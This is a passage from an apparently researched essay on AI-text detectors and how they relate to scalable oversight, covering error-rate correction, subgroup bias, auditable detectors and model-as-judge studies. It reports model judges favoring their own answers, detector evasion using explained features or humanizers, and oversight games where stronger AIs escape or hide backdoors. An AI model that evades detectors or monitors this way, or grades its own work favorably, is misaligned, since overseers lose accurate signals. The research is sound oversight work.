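The estimate can even be negative if the flag rate is below the measured false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a model's judgments about whether points in different reviews were similar, and replaced negative results with zero. The model had wrongly matched 3 of 94 test pairs, a rate of 3.2%, but with so few pairs the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated each result 10,000 times with randomly varied error rates.

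Elazar and Antoniak had a practical reason to use the correction. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, citing a rise in AI-generated ones. After correction, Alpha put the AI-written share in 2025 at 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for others. Without the correction, Alpha would have exaggerated this gap, which was the reason for the policy. Pangram, whose results they didn't correct, also showed more AI writing in review papers, but its estimates were higher, at 43.3% and 23.3%.

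### When the error rates change

A detector's error rate on texts from several years ago may not hold for current writing, because people may write differently now. The web study is the most careful attempt to deal with this problem, and it also shows how hard the problem is.

It estimates that 23.6% of web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The method is related to the Rogan–Gladen correction but more elaborate. It uses both detectors, gives different kinds of page their own false positive rates, and lets each detector's error rates shift once after 2021. The researchers then recalculated the figure under 16 other sets of assumptions. It stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% as long as they allowed for that shift and let the amount of AI text change over time. Without the shift it was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

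A smaller pilot modeled the false positive rate as drifting gradually instead of shifting once. The estimate for the end of the period then fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on the amount of drift allowed, and the data couldn't show which version was right. The study has no pages from after 2021 that are known to be human-written, so a rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false positives. The narrow range around 23.6% therefore depends on the assumption that the error rates changed once.

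In the most recent snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged, although it had caught between 34% and 73% of AI text on the benchmarks. Either Binoculars misses far more AI text on real web pages than on benchmarks, or many of open Pangram's flags are wrong. In the researchers' model, the gap comes mostly from Binoculars' errors, and Binoculars does little better than chance on the old pages. That may well be right, but then the estimate depends mostly on open Pangram, with much less of an independent check than the use of two detectors would suggest.

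To fix this, somebody has to keep collecting new text that people write under supervision, because more calculation won't help. AITDNA collected such text on a small scale. A university could collect essays that students write in an exam hall each year, although exam essays aren't quite like coursework.

### Checks by subgroup

An overall false positive rate can hide much higher rates for particular kinds of text, just as it can for groups of writers. These are the rates for old English-only pages in the web study:

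| Pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Commercial sites (.com) | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| US government sites (.gov) | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| University sites (.edu) | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

Binoculars has a lower error rate than open Pangram overall, but its rate on university pages is more than twice as high. A university that compared only the overall rates would therefore choose the wrong detector.

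Differences like these can ruin comparisons between groups. Suppose open Pangram flags 30% of both English-only and bilingual pages, and catches 72.5% of the AI text in each. Correcting for each group's false positive rate, 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones, gives AI shares of 37.5% and 3.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates to compare several language models without a good reason. The same applies to comparing first-year students with final-year students, or this year's papers with last year's.

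A badly chosen threshold can also hide bias. *Who Writes What* (2025), a study of how author roles affect detection, reproduces benchmark figures for detectors that shared a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, Binoculars flagged no human texts and another detector, GLTR, flagged 99.3% of them. Comparing groups at that threshold would show no bias in either detector.

Each group also needs its own sample of human texts, because the rule of three applies to each one separately. A college that wants to be 95% confident of a rate below 1% in each of ten groups needs at least 300 unflagged human texts from every group, or 3,000 in all. The admissions researchers found no evidence that the commercial detectors had a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. But only 1,580 applicants reported a language test over all six years, and some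 of those applied after ChatGPT's release. With so few wrong flags to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference.

### Detectors that show which features moved a score

Checking subgroups works only if somebody thinks of the right ones. It would help to know what a detector reacts to, and most trained classifiers give no indication. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a way to build a detector whose score anyone can take apart:

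1. Run texts through a language model and record its internal activity.
2. Use a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to break that activity down into thousands of features, each of which responds to only a few kinds of text.
3. Have another language model look at examples and write a short description of each feature, such as "the word 'thorough'".
4. Test each description by having a model predict from it how strongly the feature will respond to other texts, and drop the features whose descriptions predict badly.
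5. Train a simple classifier that adds up the remaining features, each with its own weight.

A user can then see how much each feature raised or lowered the score for a particular text. This doesn't have to reduce accuracy. On three collections unlike the training data, the best version had AUROCs from 0.945 to 0.968, compared with 0.856 to 0.936 for an ordinary classifier trained on the same texts.

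The method proved useful on a collection of peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences. All the classifiers that the researchers trained were almost perfect on it, even one that used only simple features such as punctuation and parts of speech. This made the researchers suspicious, and they looked at the features. One of the strongest was a double colon after a bold heading, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. A closing parenthesis followed by a period instead indicated human writing, appearing in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI ones. A detector that relies on such details could have a tiny error rate on this collection and fail as soon as someone asks the model for plain text. Dugan and colleagues are reluctant to ban formatting features, since a quirk that a model shows everywhere is real evidence. They would rather let whoever runs the detector decide case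 by case.

This only helps if the descriptions are accurate. To test them, the researchers had a model rewrite texts to remove one feature at a time, and compared the change in score with the change that the feature's weight predicted. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.81 on the peer reviews but only 0.36 to 0.62 on a general collection, so the explanations are useful but far from exact. In an informal check, about half the descriptions they tried were broader than the features they described. For example, a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" might be described as "the word Tom".

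Explanations also help people evade detection. When the researchers asked a model to make AI texts sound more human, at most 8.7% of them passed as human. When they also gave the model the list of features behind each score, and repeated this three times, between 60% and 100% passed. A forum that publishes its detector's reasons should expect the detector's sensitivity to fall.

The features help measure error rates mainly by showing what to test next. In the peer reviews, starting a sentence with "I" was one of the strongest signs of a human author. Some people never write that way, so a conference could pick out old reviews that avoid the first person and count how many its detector flags.

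## How far the scheme resembles AI supervising AI

However carefully somebody has measured a detector's error rates, its score bears on only one question: whether a language model produced the text. In scalable oversight, the overseer (the person or model that judges another model's output) usually needs to know whether the output is any good. The two arrangements compare as follows:

| | AI-text detection | Scalable oversight |
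|---|---|---|
| Overseer | A detector, usually a trained classifier | A person with help from models, or a model that people trust to judge |
| Overseen system | Whichever model the author used, if any | A known model, often one still in training |
| Question asked | Did a model write these words? | Is this work correct, useful and safe? |
| Signal used | Habits of wording | The work itself, such as an argument or what a program does when it runs |
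| Human part | Choosing the threshold, reviewing flags, deciding on penalties | Setting the standard and judging whatever people can judge with help |
| Source of truth | Records of how the text came about | A checkable answer if there is one, otherwise expert opinion |

In both cases a program checks everything so that people have less to check. The second row is the weakest match. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot was in training, so the result of each inspection would change how it cleaned. Rejecting a manuscript doesn't change the model that wrote it. The penalty falls on the author, so detectors mostly serve to police how people use AI. If a company trained a model against a detector's score, the model would probably learn to write prose that passes the detector, but its ideas might not improve.

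The last row favors detection. Once an institution has decided how much AI editing counts, the origin of a text is a fact about the past, even if nobody kept the records. Much of the work that scalable oversight is meant for has no such fact to judge it by. A team at Anthropic makes a similar distinction about its automated researchers, AI agents that each look for a way to fix one alignment failure in another model. The team considers this comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. Where success depends on flawed human judgment instead, an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed.

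### When one model grades another

Debate and similar techniques are still mostly experimental. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using one in production. Having one model grade another's answers is simpler and already common, and researchers know a fair amount about how it goes wrong.

One danger is that a judge will pass any mistake that it would have made itself. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of how alike two models' mistakes are. Plain agreement won't do, because two very accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), allows for this:

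CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question when each picks at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what the two models would reach if each kept its accuracy but their mistakes were unrelated. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, the expected agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1).

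Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, with complete confidence in every answer. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and to choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 more, so they would agree on about 65.3. If they give the same answer to 75 questions, their CAPA is (75 − 65.3)/(100 − 65.3), or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 would mean they agree no more often than their accuracy predicts.

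Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each of the 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which let the researchers measure its true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But in the multiple-choice test, the smaller Qwen model had been right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

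The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the graded model's similarity to the judge. Some of that is legitimate, because a good model resembles a good judge by being right. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. The correlation does not establish that similarity raises scores. A proper experiment would require making one model less similar to another without also making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to do that.

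The problem may be getting worse. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. If the trend has continued in newer models, replacing one company's judge with another's gives less protection than it seems to.

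Similarity between models has the opposite effect on a detector. Hans and colleagues suspect that Binoculars catches text from many models because the models resemble one another. If models are becoming more alike in their prose as well as in their mistakes, one detector should be able to cover more of them, while one model's judgment of another becomes less useful. The claim about prose is a guess, because Goel and colleagues measured answers to multiple-choice questions. This difference is one reason to be wary of applying evidence about detectors to judges, or vice versa.

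### Judges that favor their own work

The extreme case of similarity is a model that grades itself. *Self-preference* is a model judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than the quality warrants. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested five models on questions about long stories and articles. Each model answered with a short explanation, then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and discarded any verdict that changed with the order.

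The strongest model, DeepSeek-V3, estimated its own win rate against the others at 73%, but the true rate was 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, judges that recognized the answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. This correlation doesn't by itself show that recognition causes the preference, because St. Amand and colleagues found that models tend to claim authorship of text they rate highly.

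Mahbub and Feng's next experiment is better evidence. They replaced two words in a judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then recognized their own answers less often and became more accurate in cases they had gotten wrong. The same edits affected a judge's verdict much less when the answers came from two other models, so the edits hadn't simply made the answers worse.

The researchers expected to remove the rest of the bias by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Instead, self-preference rose again. With no difference in style left, the judges favored their own answers because they agreed with them. Disguising authorship can therefore remove only part of the problem. A judge that has misunderstood a story will keep preferring the answer based on that misunderstanding, regardless of who words it.

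Stricter grading criteria don't solve this either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models check outputs against criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a reply contains commas or code passes a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly marked a failed criterion as met in its own outputs, then divided that by the judge's rate for outputs from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

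On instruction-following, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two of those results were statistically significant. The bias was clearer on code, though it varied between judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 and GPT-5 a ratio of 20, while a few judges showed no bias. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts right. Its ratio is probably so large partly because it passed very few of the other models' failures. Some of what the ratio measures may be plain error, because a model that misread a programming problem when it wrote the code is likely to misread it again when it checks the code, but the overseer gets a wrong verdict in either case.

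A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The bias matters less where the criteria are exact, since a program could check them. On a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria for qualities such as tone, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did, and for some judges the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Differences this large could easily change which of two leading models scores higher.

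### Weaker overseers and stronger models

In these experiments, the judge is often about as capable as the model it grades. Scalable oversight also has to work when the overseer is weaker. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modeled this with games between an overseer and an AI system that tries to defeat it. They described ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9%. From the results of many games between real models, they calculated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability:

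| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Mafia | Identify the liar in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which side of an argument is right | 51.7% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate did best because judges improved as general ability rose, while debaters barely improved. Engels and colleagues suggest that an overseer specialized for the task might remain effective even against very persuasive systems. The games simplify the real situations, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, so the differences between games are more informative than the exact rates.

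An overseer in a game has a right answer to find, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task with no answer key, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them. Each researcher scored alone, discussed disagreements with a colleague and then revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

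The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Other researchers, who hadn't taken part in that discussion, did so an estimated 77% of the time. The lowest-scoring model matched the researcher about 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, each figure could be off by about 10 points, so Fable 5 was the only model to do better than chance, and it did so narrowly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

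Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right.

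The 77% makes the human side of the comparison look more reliable than it is. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that the researchers could talk things over and the models couldn't. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. The author also argued that a reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from an imitation discussion, but of the models tested, only Fable 5 consistently improved with more thinking time.

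Models do much better when the results of research can be measured. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power that the best human expert on each problem needed to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty is wide, but even the low end of the range puts the model ahead. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because designing an experiment and judging a proposal are different skills. Together they suggest that models' weakness is in making judgments that can't be checked against anything external, more than in research generally.

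### Why a correct flag may settle very little

Detection leaves out the part of oversight that involves judging whether a proposal is promising. Even a perfect detector would only show whether a model wrote it.

Members of LessWrong argued about this when the site announced its stricter policy in 2026. One commenter objected that people who used AI to produce good alignment research would have to do the research and then also persuade others to read it despite the AI label. The commenter doubted that anyone would spend weeks guiding a model through a serious project if the result was treated like a careless chatbot post. They wanted moderators to filter posts by content, and suggested giving trusted members a kind of credit for AI use, which they would lose if they kept posting junk.

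A moderator replied that the list of rejected posts showed what unmarked AI text would do to the site. The moderator didn't think models could do useful alignment research by themselves yet, and expected that when they could, the work would most likely come from AI companies first. The commenter accepted that an automated detector gives a valuable signal. So they disagreed less about detectors than about how well a text's origin predicts its quality, and how long that will last.

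Suppose a forum gets 100 posts a week, 40 of them AI-written, and has a detector that never makes a mistake. If 30 of the human posts and 4 of the AI posts are worth reading, rejecting every flagged post raises the share of worthwhile posts from 34% to 50%, but removes 4 good ones. Now suppose models improve until 24 of the 40 AI posts are worth reading. The same rule then lowers the share from 54% to 50% and removes 24 good posts, even though the detector is still perfectly accurate.

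The moderator's side was probably right about most of the AI posts the site was receiving at the time, but models have improved since then. Anthropic's automated researchers, which the company described in August 2026, search the literature, propose methods and train models to test them. If one of them also wrote up its results, a perfect detector would flag the paper as AI-written.

Scalable oversight is mainly meant for AI companies, where people often already know whether AI did the work. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. A flawless detector would flag at least three-quarters of that code, but it would not help reviewers find the part with a hidden flaw, which is the overseer's task in the Backdoor Code game.

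The evidence a detector uses is also poorly suited to oversight. It consists of habits of style, which can change while the work stays the same, whereas a gap in a proof remains even if the author rewrites the proof in plainer English. Mahbub and Feng made a model less likely to recognize its own answer by swapping in just two synonyms. In Epoch AI's tests of commercial detectors, about one in eight passages escaped detection when the model writing them had been given five samples of an author's prose. Bowman and colleagues wanted oversight methods that keep working once models pass human level. Detection isn't guaranteed to, because even the best possible detector is limited by how much human and machine prose still differ.

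Post-training has so far made models' prose easier to recognize, so the stylistic signal that detectors use won't necessarily fade. But oversight shouldn't depend on the next model having a recognizable style.

Debate should leave the judge able to see why one side is right, while a detector gives an editor a number that most people can't confirm by reading the text. Bowman and colleagues' experiments suggest testing whether a tool extends human judgment by checking whether a person using it does better than both the person alone and the tool alone. A detector would fail this test with a reviewer who is no better at spotting AI text than the university lecturers, but it might pass with one who is unusually good at it.

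This last objection is weaker than the others, because much of scalable oversight has the same problem. The safety researchers in *TASTE* could hardly confirm one another's verdicts before discussing them, and people who check a model's answers tend to drift towards agreeing with it. Few of the methods now under study would qualify as scalable oversight if people had to be able to verify every result themselves.

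### The case for counting detection as oversight

Whether detection counts as scalable oversight depends partly on whose definition we use. A detector saves human attention, which was Amodei and colleagues' concern: on the forum with 10,000 posts, it left moderators with 990 to read. It hardly helps with work that is too difficult for people to judge, which was Bowman and colleagues' concern. But Bodkin and colleagues consider volume the more urgent problem, and they know of no published work on extending human oversight to cope with it. If they are right, a filter that takes little effort to run and sends people to the right tenth of the texts is a serious contribution, provided that knowing whether AI wrote a text helps predict whether it has problems.

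A detector can also be far weaker than the model whose text it checks. Pangram's classifier could not be expected to find an error in a frontier model's proof, yet it recognizes most of that model's ordinary prose. Its much higher success rate can't be compared fairly with the 10% at a gap of 400 Elo points, because the stronger side in those games is trying to win, whereas nobody has tried to disguise ordinary chatbot prose. Text that someone has put through a humanizer is a closer equivalent, and Pangram's detection rate on such text ranges from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

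A narrow tool has the advantage that people can test it properly. A detector is used to settle one question, whether a text is AI-written, and an archive of old documents supplies thousands of texts with known answers with almost no effort. *TASTE* required much more work. Four researchers assessed each set of proposals, and for every five sets each of them spent 90 minutes scoring and another hour in discussion. The 45 sets took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for every pair in the finished benchmark, and the result still had a margin of 10 points either way. A developer can show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand texts of a certain kind, but nobody can currently show anything similar for a model that judges research.

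The same abundance of labels makes a detector easier to repair. When a new model appears, the detector's developers can generate a few thousand texts with it, which they know are AI-written, and retrain the detector on them. Until then, the detector will miss some of the new model's text. A blind spot in an AI judge of research proposals is harder to fix, because somebody first has to notice it, and then experts have to agree on the answer for each new example.

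A detector also need not share the mistakes of the model that wrote the text. A model judge may accept a false claim because it learned the same falsehood. A classifier that responds to sentence rhythm and word choice doesn't assess the claim, so a persuasive argument can't make it accept the claim. Goel and colleagues' other main experiment suggests that such differences are useful in an overseer. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. On average, the stronger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the weaker models' 79.2%. They gained most on tasks where the two models' mistakes overlapped least.

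Part of that gain came from knowledge that the stronger model lacked. The researchers looked at questions that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong even after training on the true answers. After learning from the weaker model instead, the stronger one got 42% of them right. An overseer that knows different things can therefore be useful even if it knows less overall.

This argument applies only partly to detectors. The overseers in that experiment got different things right about the task than their students did, whereas a detector doesn't assess whether a claim is true, so it can neither share nor correct a model's errors about chemistry. Two detectors can also share errors with each other. The advantage of not sharing a model's errors shrinks if the detector is a general-purpose model with a prompt, because it reads the text's argument and details in it can mislead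 it, as old dates misled Claude Opus 5.5.

The best argument for detection is that the overseer sometimes needs to know whether a person or an AI wrote a text. An examiner who wants to see what a student can write unaided has no use for a chatbot's essay, however good it is. LessWrong wants readers to be able to take a post as its author's testimony, and better AI writing would not make "I was surprised by this" true if nobody was surprised. In these cases, a correct flag gives the overseer all or most of the information they need, and the forum in the invented example would have a reason to keep its rule even after AI posts became better than human ones.

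Scalable oversight also raises questions about who wrote a text. Knowing which model wrote an answer lets a developer choose a judge from a different family, which should reduce self-preference. The developer usually knows this already, but is less likely to know whether its human raters' judgments are their own. *TASTE* treats researchers' scores as the truth, and companies train and test models on the opinions of paid raters. If some of these people paste in a chatbot's answer, a model's opinion replaces the human judgment that the process depends on. This is plausible, given how many reviews at *Organization Science* already involve AI. A detector could check the comments that raters write to explain their scores, but it wouldn't help with a bare score from 1 to 5, or with a rater who asks a chatbot for its opinion and rewords it.
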